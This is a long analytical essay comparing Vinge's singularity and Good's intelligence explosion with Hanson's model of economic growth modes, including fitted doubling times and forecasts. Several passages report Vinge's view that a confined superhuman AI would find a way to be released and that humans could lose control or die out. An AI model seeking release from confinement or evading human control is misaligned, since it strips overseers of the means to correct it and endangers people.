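# One singularity or several: economic growth, the end of the human era, and whether either predicts the other

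## Vinge's claim, Hanson's count and three rival answers

In writing about the far future, a singularity is a change after which the old ways of predicting events stop working. The word comes from mathematics, where it names a point at which a function breaks down, for example by going to infinity. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used it for the arrival of minds greater than human ones, which he expected to end the human era. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, uses it for a sudden jump in the growth rate of the world economy, and he finds at least two such jumps in the past. Economic history is evidence about how the human era might end if these jumps are the same kind of event as the one Vinge expected, but otherwise it may have no bearing on the question.

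### Vinge's forecast and Good's argument

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He kept to those dates in *The Technological Singularity* (2010), his notes for a talk at an AI conference, which leaves the forecast four years to run.

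He listed four ways it might happen: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and the steady improvement of hardware was his main reason for the date. He also said it would count against his prediction if hardware progress levelled off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work. The world would then have very powerful machines but no runaway.

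Vinge based his expectations of the event on a comparison of problem-solving speeds. Animals mostly solve problems at the pace of natural selection, which tests variants by whether they survive. Humans can test possible solutions in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds able to run such tests at far higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals. They would also speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent minds.

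The phrase "end of the human era" is loose. In a 1995 conversation in Wired magazine, archived by Elon University, Vinge said that machines smarter than any human are the end of the human era. In this sense, the era ends when humans are no longer the most capable beings. In the 1993 paper, he expected humans to lose control as well. He thought a confined superhuman mind would find a way to get released, and competition would favour minds without strict safety rules. He named physical extinction as one possible outcome, so it is a possible consequence of the event rather than part of its definition.

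The core of the argument comes from an older paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in which the British statistician Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could then design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that people would need to invent nothing more after the first such machine, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

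Good answered two objections. The first came from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless because it is easier to make people in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be a waste of money, but thought it fairly probable that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. The second objection was that a machine might refuse to design its own replacement, as one did in a science-fiction story. Good replied that it could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

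The weak step in Good's argument is the one he called unquestionable. A machine that can design a better machine might make only a small improvement, or take a long time to make it. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress could be very slow. Good gave no rate of improvement. He also thought it more probable than not that the machine would exist within the twentieth century, and it did not.

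Vinge accepted the runaway Good described but rejected his proviso about docility. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching singularity in human history, but Vinge read him as meaning the acceleration of normal technical progress. Vinge thought that without superhuman minds, such progress would bring only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorb. His definition of the Singularity requires superhuman intelligence, so no rate of economic growth, however high, would qualify by itself.

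Good did try to put a money value on the machine, perhaps half in jest. Someone had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth £100 billion or more to the world. Good suggested a million times that for an ultraintelligent machine, a "megakeynes", but said it was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative, since the machine might help the human race survive or might make it redundant. Even without adjusting for inflation since the 1960s, a megakeynes is more than 800 times world output in 2025.

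### World product and doubling time

World product is the value of everything the world produces in a year, or the gross domestic product (GDP) of every country added up. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026), a World Bank series on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives about $118 trillion for 2025, up 6% from $112 trillion in 2024. That increase reflects price rises and exchange-rate movements as well as real growth. Real growth was 3.5% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund expects 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Comparisons over centuries need the same kind of adjustment, and Our World in Data (2026) publishes an adjusted series that starts in the year 1.

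Suppose an economy produces 100 units this year and grows by 3.5% every year. Next year it produces 103.5, and the year after that 107.1, because the second 3.5% applies to the larger amount. After 20 years it reaches about 199, after 40 about 396, and after 60 about 788. Growth by a constant percentage is exponential growth. The time such an economy takes to become twice as large, here a little over 20 years, is its doubling time. If g is the yearly growth rate, the doubling time in years is

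ln 2 / ln(1 + g),

so at 3.1% it lengthens to just under 23 years.

The yearly additions in this example grow from 3.5 units in the first year to nearly 27 in the sixtieth, but the doubling time stays the same. This often confuses people, because exponential growth on an ordinary graph always seems to shoot upwards just before the present, whatever year the graph is drawn. The upturn is not evidence of a real break in the growth record, which would be a change in the doubling time.

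### Hanson's article

In *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article in the June 2008 issue of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Hanson argued that singularities have already happened. He defined a singularity as an overwhelming departure from earlier trends followed by very rapid change, which does not require superhuman minds. Farming was one and industry another; with industry, the doubling time of world product fell from about 900 years to about 15. Between these jumps, the economy grew at a roughly steady exponential rate, or growth mode, and each jump was a switch to a much faster mode. Hanson thought another switch could follow, most likely caused by machines that can do most human mental work, because the economy is always short of human time and attention.

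It is unclear whether Hanson was as confident as the opening of his article suggests. In print, he expects a discontinuity more dramatic than the farming and industrial revolutions. On his blog, he called that a bit too bold and gave the wording of his last draft, in which such a change "may" come and would be "just as dramatic" as those two. Later in the article, he calls it foolish to expect every pattern to continue and foolish to ignore the patterns there are, which is probably the fairest statement of his position.

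Hanson assumed less than Vinge did, arguing that very fast growth requires only machines that do most important mental tasks about as well as people, regardless of how quickly their intelligence then increases. In principle, a growth-mode switch could come even if no machine was cleverer than the cleverest human. Humans might remain the most capable and still lose much of their economic importance, because Hanson expected human labour to stop earning most of the world's income.

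### The reader's comment

That same month, a reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, left a short comment. The reader called the work impressive and disputed none of its figures, but questioned where the singularities are and offered two alternatives to Hanson's answer.

Perhaps there have been no singularities. Some extreme environmentalists, the reader noted, regard humans as one very successful animal species, so that the growth of humanity and its GDP is no more significant than a rise in the number of dinosaurs. Someone with this view can accept the whole growth record, including the shortening doubling time, and deny only that one species' output is the right thing to measure. This view would leave Vinge's forecast without a precedent but would not refute it. It also leaves unclear whether superintelligence would be the first singularity or another successful newcomer.

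The reader thought it more likely that humans are special, but that nobody can use human GDP to predict what Vinge called the end of the human era. On this view, the evolution of humanity is the only singularity so far, because it alone changed the optimisation process, which is whatever reliably finds rare, good designs among a vast number of possible ones. That process had worked by exchanging DNA, and then it worked by exchanging thoughts in words. The reader added that AI might cause another such leap.

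The reader counted one singularity in the past and allowed for another, without predicting it. The reader left out farming and industry, presumably because farmers and engineers kept improving things as hunters had, by sharing ideas in words, though they got results faster.

The answer also links two claims, though a person could hold either without the other. Someone could think GDP useless for predicting the end of the human era and still count farming and industry as real breaks in the history of wealth. Someone else could count only one past break and still expect world product to climb steeply as the next one approached. The reader went from the unpredictability to the count with the words "so that" but gave no argument, so each claim needs its own evidence.

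Vinge's own view of history is close to this. In his essay for the same issue of IEEE Spectrum, which Gizmodo excerpted, he named the rise of humans within the animal kingdom as the most recent event of the Singularity's magnitude, which leaves out farming and industry. In 2010 he explained that the Singularity would differ in kind from those two revolutions because the leading intellects afterwards would be beyond human understanding. By then he also thought that the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex life forms appeared about half a billion years ago, might be an even better comparison. His 1993 paper attributes the human advantage to what one person can simulate mentally, whereas Hanson's reader attributed it to what people pass to one another, and those two abilities need not have appeared at the same time.

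Hanson gives the remaining answer, that there have been several singularities and that they are a guide to the next. Besides farming and industry, he allowed for two older and much more speculative ones. One of these, the switch from an era of growing animal brains to the era of human hunters, is the reader's single break, so the reader was removing entries from Hanson's list rather than proposing a new one. Hanson's method is largely what forecasters call the outside view, which starts from the record of similar cases, whereas the inside view starts from the causes at work in the case at hand. He also takes the inside view when he reasons about machines and labour, but he uses the record to suggest how large and sudden the next jump might be. The record's value depends on whether the cases really are similar. The change from farming to industry is evidence about a change from human to machine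 designers if both belong to one class, but if the reader was right, they do not, and Hanson's data, though good, are about the wrong kind of event.

Two questions remain. The first is how many breaks there are, which we cannot answer until we decide whether we mean breaks in output, in the growth rate of output, or in the process that produces new designs. The second is whether growth and the end of the human era predict each other. That means asking whether past jumps in world product are evidence that superintelligence is coming, and whether superintelligence, if it came, would appear in the figures as a jump in world product.

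## What counts as a singularity, and what counts as the end of the human era

Writers use four main definitions of a singularity. The mathematical one is a finite-time blow-up, in which a quantity grows without limit as time t approaches a fixed date T, as 1/(T − t) does. Exponential growth never does this, since it is finite at every date. Hanson means a growth-mode switch, and in his account everything stays finite. Vinge means the arrival of superintelligence, a mind or system of minds far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work. Others mean a limit of prediction, a date beyond which people living earlier cannot forecast what the world will be like.

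Almost nobody forecasts that anything will literally become infinite. Vinge, replying to critics in 1998, said he did not expect it either. He had in mind general relativity, where a singularity is a place at which a smooth, simple model fails and physicists need a more complicated one. He thought the hint of infinity was probably the word's greatest weakness, and it has caused some confusion. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, complains that people mistake the technological singularity for a mathematical one and then ignore it as unphysical.

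The limit of prediction is an odd definition of a singularity because it depends on who is predicting. In a mailing-list post, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) pointed out that such a singularity would not occur for him if he found some meaningful prediction to make about the future of intelligence, even if change became immensely fast and computing power exploded. He suggested calling it "the horizon" instead. Vinge later agreed that "horizon" was the right word for what a person who became greater than human would see, but he kept "singularity" because "horizon" suggested to him the same people moving along to better things. He expected a change more like the one from an embryo to a child.

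### The exchange of 1998

Hanson invited comments on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998). Bostrom's comment separated three claims. The first, verticality, is that technological development will at some point become extremely fast. The second, superintelligence, is that people will create superhuman artificial intelligence. The third, unpredictability, is that nobody today can know what the world will be like beyond a certain point.

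Vinge seemed to believe all three, so Bostrom asked what to say if one of them turned out to be false. Suppose that progress becomes very fast and superintelligence arrives, but people forecast the results fairly well. We could say either that there was no singularity, or that there was one and Vinge was mistaken about its nature. Bostrom called this choice purely verbal, but worth settling so that people would stop talking past each other.

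Rapid progress and machines overtaking humans can also occur separately. Bostrom thought that mature nanotechnology, which could build almost anything molecule by molecule, would make progress very fast by today's standards even without superintelligence. He would not have called that a singularity, because people would still need years to design complex machines. Sandberg describes the opposite case, which he calls a linear takeover. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence, given by a + bt, starts very low at a and rises by b each year. The machines eventually overtake humans without any acceleration. People would still be surprised, because they notice differences near their own level much more than differences far below it.

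Bostrom doubted Unpredictability most. He expected a superintelligence to send a wave of colonisation into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and several competing superintelligences to respond to ordinary economic incentives. He also argued that the makers' values would largely determine what a superintelligence did, so anyone who knew those values could forecast the outcome. This last argument is rather hopeful, since the makers would have to succeed in giving the machine the values they intended, and Bostrom admitted that a serious mistake could prevent that. Even without this argument, one reliable prediction would be enough to refute Unpredictability, which holds that none is possible.

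In reply, Vinge reduced his position to two claims. Creating superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and it would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He called Verticality "just a plausible side effect". He still leaned intuitively towards the stronger view that superhumans would be unknowable, but said he had no decisive argument for it. He had even come to take seriously the idea of a creature whose conscious part was no deeper than a human's but whose intuition was extraordinarily good. He expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one because it would be safer, and his concept allowed either.

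Hanson had organised the discussion around Vinge because he wanted one definite claim to criticise. Exasperated, he concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson wrote that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon superhumans would arrive and how fast things would then change, but that these opinions were not part of the concept and Vinge would not defend them.

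The complaint that the concept is empty is about half right. "Qualitatively less understandable" has no measure, so even after the event it would be hard to show that Vinge had been wrong. The claim that superhuman minds are coming soon is easier to test, because it would be wrong if decades passed without any. Vinge also used the concept to suggest signs to watch for, which he could not have done if it were empty. If engineers kept to deterministic methods, he would bet on large software systems failing under their own complexity. If they turned to non-deterministic, biological approaches for very powerful hardware, he thought the Singularity was probably on its way. Developers now train large neural networks instead of writing out their rules, so the second sign has arguably appeared.

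In another post, Hanson accepted the milder wording and said the central issue was timing. He thought most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants, given a billion years of improving technology, might build superhuman minds and a world we can hardly picture. Vinge expected the minds within a few decades and the transformation within a few years after that, and Hanson wanted an argument that both would happen so soon.

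### Three schools and nine meanings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, divided singularity thinkers into three schools in an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (MIRI, 2007). Accelerating Change, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's school, holds that technology helps produce more technology, so change accelerates and the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Thinkers in Vinge's school, the Event Horizon, observe that human brains have produced all progress so far, and they expect better brains to produce a different kind of future. Good and Yudkowsky belong to the Intelligence Explosion school, which extends Good's idea of runaway improvement in machine intelligence to any mind that technology makes smarter, including a human one.

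In these modest forms the three views support one another, but their strong forms conflict. Strong believers in Accelerating Change think that technology follows smooth curves, which can give fairly precise dates for new inventions. Strong believers in the Event Horizon think that nobody can predict a mind smarter than their own, just as nobody can predict the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue without playing as well as it does. In the strong form of the Intelligence Explosion, each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence surges until it reaches physical limits. Someone who extends the present rate of computer improvement to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, therefore has to reject the strong forms of both the other views. The chess example is weaker than it looks, because a spectator who cannot predict Deep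 Blue's individual moves can still predict that it will beat most opponents.

Yudkowsky would not count a definition of the Singularity as a school unless conclusions followed from it. For this reason, he objected to those who defined it as the moment when technological development is fastest, just before it slows down. Hanson's growth-mode switch meets this requirement, because he uses past switches to draw conclusions about the next one. But it fits none of the three schools, because Hanson describes sudden jumps rather than Kurzweil's smooth curve, is willing to forecast what comes afterwards, and does not need machines that improve themselves for his argument.

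Sandberg gives a longer list of nine meanings: accelerating change, self-improving technology, an intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, a prediction horizon, a phase transition (a shift to a new form of organisation), a crisis brought on by growing complexity, the inflexion point at which growth begins to slow, and infinite progress in a finite time. He credits Bostrom with first noticing the three main groups, which are accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. He observes that Vinge's 1993 paper uses several of the meanings at once.

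Sandberg classifies Hanson's model as accelerating change, phase transition and inflexion point. He calls it unique in having several past singularities, by which he means radical phase transitions. So Hanson's use of the plural is a minority usage, but not wrong. Its drawback is that "phase transition" is so broad that two events it covers may have little in common beyond a new arrangement of parts. The term can include the replacement of humans by machines, and Sandberg's related examples from biology include the origin of multicellular life.

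Some recent work defines a mechanism instead of an event. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes explosions by the feedback loops that would drive them. AI might speed up its own progress by improving software alone, or it might also need to improve chip technology, or both chip technology and chip production. An intelligence explosion is a narrower subject than the singularity, but a forecast about a particular loop is easier to prove wrong.

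### Four ways for the human era to end

Vinge's phrase "the end of the human era" has at least four senses. In the first, humans are no longer the most capable minds. Vinge used the phrase this way in 1995, and Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* similarly dates the break to when humans stop being the most intelligent species on the planet.

In the second sense, human labour stops mattering to the economy. In 1993, Vinge expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs and leave productive work to an ever smaller elite, until the predictions of real technological unemployment came true. He saw this as a symptom of the approaching Singularity that would begin before it.

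In the third sense, humans lose control of what happens. Vinge wrote of a runaway "beyond any hope of control". Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, describes the singularity as a discontinuity after which our fate depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents. This condition is weaker, because those interactions might leave people with much of what they wanted. In the fourth sense, humans die out.

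These need not happen in order or together, though people often treat them as stages of one process. Labour could lose its value while humans were still the most capable minds, as Hanson's forecast allows. People who no longer worked might still own the machines and vote on what to do with them. People might also lose control of the machines but survive. Vinge thought extinction might not be the scariest possibility, and asked his readers to consider the different ways humans relate to animals. Extinction also does not require superintelligence. In 1998 Vinge considered self-destruction with weapons of mass destruction quite plausible, and even thought it would explain the absence of visible aliens better than the Singularity would.

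The step from ability to control most needs an argument. In his 1998 comment, the physicist Michael Nielsen noted that Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that very intelligent beings may have neither the wish nor the capacity to dominate everyone else's affairs. Humans and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, depending on what "dominant" means. Vinge liked the comparison and accepted that superhumans might prefer to live somewhere different from us, but added that some second- and third-rate superhumans might unfortunately still be stuck where we are.

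### Five cases

The table applies all eight senses to four past developments and to the event that Vinge forecast.

| Sense | Origin of humans | Farming | Industrial revolution | Large corporation | Future superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-time blow-up | No | No | No | No | No |
| Growth-mode switch | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | No, part of industry | Unknown |
| Arrival of superintelligence | No, but far above other animals | No | No | Disputed | Yes, by definition |
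| Limit of prediction | Nobody was forecasting | Probably | Largely | Partly | Disputed |
| Humans no longer the ablest minds | No | No | No | Disputed | Yes, by definition |
| Human labour stops mattering | No | No | No | No | Likely, not certain |
| Humans lose control | No | No | No | Partly, at most | Possible |
| Humans die out | No | No | No | No | Possible |

The "perhaps" for the origin of humans reflects very thin data. Sandberg reports that Hanson's statistical fit gave a doubling time of about 224,000 years for the hunting era, but showed only slight signs of an earlier mode based on the growth of brains. Without that earlier mode, the origin of humans would not be a switch between growth modes.

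The prediction row is the least useful. According to a mailing-list post from July 1998, people in 1798 could not predict 1898, and people in 1898 could not predict 1998. If that is enough for a singularity, there is one every century, and the limit of prediction moves forward with the observer. If a singularity requires that people can foresee nothing at all, there has never been one, since anybody in 1798 could have predicted that people in 1898 would still farm, trade and quarrel. Vinge's milder claim avoids both results by comparing one period with another, but that comparison requires a way to measure understanding.

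Farming and industry get nearly the same answers throughout the table, and they clearly count only in the growth row. A future superintelligence could resemble them in that row if it also speeds up growth. If the fifth row asks whether newcomers surpassed the most capable minds on Earth, the origin of humans is the only past case that qualifies, because humans surpassed the other animals. This fits Vinge's choice of precedent.

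### Are companies already superhuman?

The disputed entries for the corporation come from Damien Sullivan, another contributor in 1998, who argued that the Singularity had already happened or was under way. Nobody fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, yet companies make both. Sullivan pictured the modern economy as an ocean of human minds that exchange thoughts and wishes through language, writing and prices. Groups form in it for projects that nobody could fully understand, such as war production in the 1940s or the Moon landings, and dissolve when the work is over. A chief executive has only a human mind but bases decisions on far more thinking than one person could do.

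Sullivan expected direct links between brains to transform individuals but to change larger groups much less, mainly by making an existing process more efficient. In his view, language, money, writing and law had already produced the superhuman accomplishments. Vinge recalled that he had heard the idea before, from an audience member at a 1982 AI conference who said this version of the Singularity had happened centuries ago. In a 1996 essay, Vinge had used the corporation as a model for later minds, because companies can compete without the losers' knowledge being lost, and can grow or split up as the work requires. But he regarded the idea of a living corporation as, for the time being, a whimsy or a legal contrivance.

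If a singularity requires only something that achieves what no single person could achieve or understand, Sullivan is right. His claim is harder to defend if the standard is "nearly all mental work". A company does well at jobs that managers can divide, but at jobs they can't, such as seeing the point of a joke or having one good idea, it is about as good as its best employee and usually slower. Vinge had drawn a similar line in 1993 between weak superhumanity, a human-level mind running very fast, and strong superhumanity, a better kind of mind. He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. The same doubt applies to a company, which adds people rather than speed.

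A company also consists of humans, so it cannot displace humans as the leading species. Companies have not made human labour worthless either, since they are among its main buyers. It is less clear whether humans remain in control, because no one runs a market, but owners and governments can still direct a company or close it. Companies have therefore not ended the human era in any of the four senses, although individuals have lost some influence to organisations.

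Sullivan's argument is awkward for people who expect a runaway. If companies are superhuman even in the weak sense, then superhuman systems have been designing better tools and better companies for a long time, and the world economy has not exploded. A defender of Good can answer that companies have improved nearly everything except the human brain, and that machines could improve their own equivalent of it. This answer is probably right, but it means that a runaway depends on self-improvement, whereas Vinge attributed it to superhuman ability itself. Companies might also lead to something stronger. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of part of a later book by Bostrom, different kinds of superintelligence are directly good at different tasks, but each could ultimately lead to the others.

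Sullivan also wrote that human beings might dissolve into an inhuman soup of thinking abilities while an economist saw only a modest increase in national output. The human era would then end without a switch in growth mode.

### What remains without the word

The argument over "one or several" is partly about the word "singularity", because one person could accept Hanson's switches in growth mode, the blog reader's single change in the optimisation process and Vinge's forecast without contradiction.

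Hanson and Yudkowsky had a version of this argument in 1998. Hanson explained that he had asked about Vinge's concept to keep the Singularity from becoming "all things to all people". Yudkowsky answered that Vinge had noticed the Singularity, not invented it, and that he was asking about the one on Earth. Each had a point. Without a fixed concept, someone defending one claim can always retreat to another, as Bostrom's three-way division shows, but fixing the concept does not settle what will happen on Earth.

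Some of the disagreement would therefore remain even if everyone used the same definitions. Bostrom and Vinge gave similar dates for superhuman AI but differed over how much anyone could know about the world after it. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1997) outlined a case for its arrival within the first third of this century. Max More, another of the 1998 commenters, expected slower change than Vinge did. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity" because superintelligences would have to work through slower institutions and physical processes.

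The other factual question is whether past growth-mode switches and superintelligence belong to one class, which is easy to assume because both are called singularities. Sandberg doubts that historical data on the rate of change can support or refute either the intelligence explosion or the prediction horizon, because people who use the data this way already assume that the singularity comes from a large-scale process now under way. Hanson's sequence of growth modes is the most developed attempt to find such a process in the economic record.

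## Several singularities: history as a sequence of growth modes

Hanson announced the statistical model behind his 2008 article in June 1998, in a short mailing-list post, *Long-Run Growth Trends*. He explained it fully in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), which he revised in 2000. In *A note on historical economic growth* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, calls the paper the main attempt he knows of to explore whether an even faster growth mode could follow industry.

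### Why growth would be steady and then jump

Hanson expects growth to be steady most of the time because of diminishing returns. Most innovations improve one part of a large system, and even a spectacular improvement in one part does little for the whole. The computing power a given sum could buy doubled every couple of years, for example, but people typing letters hardly noticed. The world economy has more parts than any other human system, so it should improve most smoothly. Growth slows as innovators use up the easy ideas, and speeds up as a larger economy explores more ideas. If these two effects roughly cancel, growth is exponential. Hanson found no acceleration in the figures for 1950 to 2003 that he could attribute to any particular technology.

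Some activities always grow faster than the economy around them, but they nearly always slow down once the size of that economy limits them. Very rarely, according to Hanson, a faster process changes the economy so much that the whole economy speeds up to match. His simplest explanation for why the faster growth did not start earlier is that a growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Alternatively, a larger economy may have more chances to discover a new mode.

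In both answers, a switch depends on the size of the economy rather than the date, which is a reason to measure a mode's length in doublings instead of years. Neither answer explains why each mode should last for a similar number of doublings, a pattern Hanson takes from the historical record.

### Combining the modes

The record consists of 54 estimates of world product. Most come from *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present* (De Long 1998), which derives early output largely from population. Hanson replaced the estimates for dates before 10,000 BC with two newer population estimates, of about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million in 750,000 BC.

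The simplest model adds several exponentials together. Each stands for one mode, and a faster one starts out negligibly small but eventually outgrows the rest. In such a sum, the old and new economies exist side by side without affecting each other, so the growth rates alone decide how quickly one takes over. Hanson wanted the speed of the switch to vary, so he also used a form that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, the combined output is

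C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

With a = 1, C is the ordinary sum of x and y. If a is very large, C is practically equal to the larger of the two, and the switch is instantaneous.

The growth rate of C follows in a few steps. If x grows at rate g_x, then x^a grows at a·g_x, and likewise y^a grows at a·g_y. The growth rate of their sum is an average of these two rates, weighted by size. Raising the sum to the power 1/a divides its growth rate by a, which leaves

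growth of C = (1 − w)·g_x + w·g_y, where w = y^a / (x^a + y^a).

The economy's growth rate is therefore always somewhere between those of the two modes, and exactly halfway when they are equal in size. The weight w, which we can think of as the new mode's share, follows an S-shaped curve. It rises from 10% to 90% in about

4.4 / (a·(g_y − g_x)) years,

so halving a makes the switch take twice as long. As a approaches zero, the switch never finishes and growth stays at the average of the two rates. (Hanson describes this case as multiplying x by y, which would add the rates, but the formula gives their average.)

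Hanson also gives the parameter *a* an economic meaning. When *a* is above 1, the two modes mostly replace each other, as farming and hunting did when they competed for land and labour. When it is below 1, they help each other, as farming and industry did when better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

### The fitted modes

Hanson got a good fit with three modes in the CES form, or with four in the ordinary sum. He included the growth of animal brains only for comparison.

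| Mode | Doubling time, CES | Leads from, CES | Doublings of world product, CES | Doubling time, sum | Leads from, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain growth | 34 million years | 550 million BC | About 16 (of brain size) | 34 million years | 550 million BC |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 | 230,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | 860 years | 4700 BC |
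| Unnamed | – | – | – | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 | 15 years | 1903 |

The fitted value of a is 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. By the formula above, farming's share rose from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, roughly 1% of the time the hunting economy took to double. The same rise in industry's share takes about 430 years, from about 1800 to the 2230s, which is nearly half the doubling time under farming. In an ordinary sum of the same two modes, it would take only 40 years. The 2008 article says that each switch took much less time than the previous mode took to double, which is true of the switch to farming but somewhat overstated for the switch to industry.

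The average error is 1.7% for the CES form and 1.8% for the sum, against 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, a single formula in which growth keeps accelerating. Hanson fitted the logarithms of the data, so these percentages presumably refer to the logarithms, and the typical error in output is much larger. They can't be errors in world product itself, because on De Long's figures world product fell slightly between the years 1 and 350, while an economy doubling every 909 years would have grown by about 30%. No smooth curve of that kind comes within 2% of both figures. Both of Hanson's models have eight adjustable parameters, considerably more than a hyperbola needs, which explains some of their better fit.

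The programmer Hal Finney read a draft in March 2000 and questioned the last row of the table. He doubted that industry could keep doubling every 6.3 years, or growing 11.6% a year. He also asked whether agriculture still produced more than industry, as the model seemed to imply for every year before about 2020. Hanson replied that the world was in the middle of the switch, when growth is only half its final rate, so the observed doubling time of 15 years was consistent with the model. He said he would try to look into the question about agriculture.

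In the revised paper, Hanson conceded that the old mode cannot literally be farming, because it has to include much of the non-farm economy. He looked for the new mode among activities that were already growing at a suitable speed before the switch. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double, and the number of American engineers had doubled every 10 years. He tentatively suggested that industry's real novelty was the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists. The idea is attractive, but it makes the industrial mode hard to identify independently of the growth curve that defines it.

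Finney's message also shows that the table's farming and industry rows are stable, while its hunting row is not. He quoted the fitted figures from the draft, where the data began at one million BC. The doubling times for farming and industry were 908 and 6.3 years, almost the same as in the revision. But the draft had two hunting modes, the later of which doubled every 130,000 years. The newer population estimates merged them into one mode that doubled every 224,000 years, and raised the speed-up at farming from about 140-fold to about 250-fold.

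### What the model would have predicted in 1900

Hanson also fitted both models to the data up to 1900 only, then compared their forecasts with the next hundred years. The sum predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, and in his data it grew 37-fold. The CES form predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it had industry taking the lead in about 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the final doubling time was 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data, and Hanson concluded that the model predicts growth rates better than dates.

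The sum's forecast is impressive, but the test was not blind, because Hanson already knew how the twentieth century had gone when he chose the form of each model. He also tried only one cut-off date in the paper. The world had not grown at anything like the rate implied by the stable doubling time by either 1900 or 2000, so the agreement may come from the shape of the curve as much as from the data.

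The 37-fold increase also depends on how new goods are counted. De Long estimated that about three-quarters of the world's spending goes on things that did not exist in 1800. He therefore multiplied the total growth in output per head since 1800 by four, "somewhat arbitrarily" in his words, and published a second series without this adjustment, in which world product rose only 19-fold in the twentieth century. Finney was alarmed to learn of the factor of four, because he thought product quality too subjective to measure over centuries. Counting new goods in some way is reasonable, since few people would accept their present income if they could spend it only on goods from 1800. But the adjustment adds about 0.7 percentage points to every year's growth after 1800, so a test of growth rates has to allow for it. Without the adjustment, the doubling time for 1950 to 2000 is nearly 18 years rather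 than 15.

### How fast the next mode would be

Hanson assumes that the next switch will speed up growth by about as much as earlier ones did. In the 2008 article, he gives a range of 60 to 250 times and says that an economy now doubling about every 15 years would soon double every week to a month. However, dividing 15 years by 60 to 250 gives a doubling time of about three weeks to three months. The published range of a week to a month fits the 6.3-year doubling time instead, which gives nine days to about five and a half weeks, but that figure does not appear in the article.

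He had already used a figure close to 6.3 years in an earlier essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*. He wrote there that the switch to industry was not over and that the doubling time was slowly approaching about six years, which would make industry 150 times as fast as farming. The article's lower figure of 60 comes from comparing farming's doubling time of 900 years with the observed 15, so its forecast seems to combine a speed-up based on the 15-year doubling time with a starting point based on the 6.3-year one.

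In the paper, dividing a doubling time of 6.3 years by the three speed-ups in the CES model gives 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks, which Hanson called a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate. The precision comes from the choice of model, since the same method with the ordinary sum gives 0.05 (under three weeks), 0.1, 1 or 4 years. His first post had given one month to four years. The abstract of a later version is more cautiously worded, saying the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

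Hanson's scenarios leave so little warning because, under the formula for the length of a switch, a faster new mode takes over sooner. If the next mode doubled every 2.3 weeks and *a* were again 0.094, its share would rise from 10% to 90% in about three years. With farming's value of *a*, the rise would take about six weeks. In Hanson's own example, the new mode adds 6% to the growth rate in 2041 (a 4% rate would become 4.24%), after adding less than 0.4% the year before. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040.

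### When it would come

To estimate when the industrial mode will end, Hanson assumes that it will last for about as many doublings as an earlier mode did. The estimate depends on which model he uses, how he counts the doublings and which earlier mode he picks.

| Model and count | Compared with earlier economic modes | Compared with brain growth |
|---|---|---|
| CES, doublings that the mode adds to world product | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
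| CES, doublings of the mode's own output while it leads | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |
| Sum, doublings that the mode adds to world product | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |

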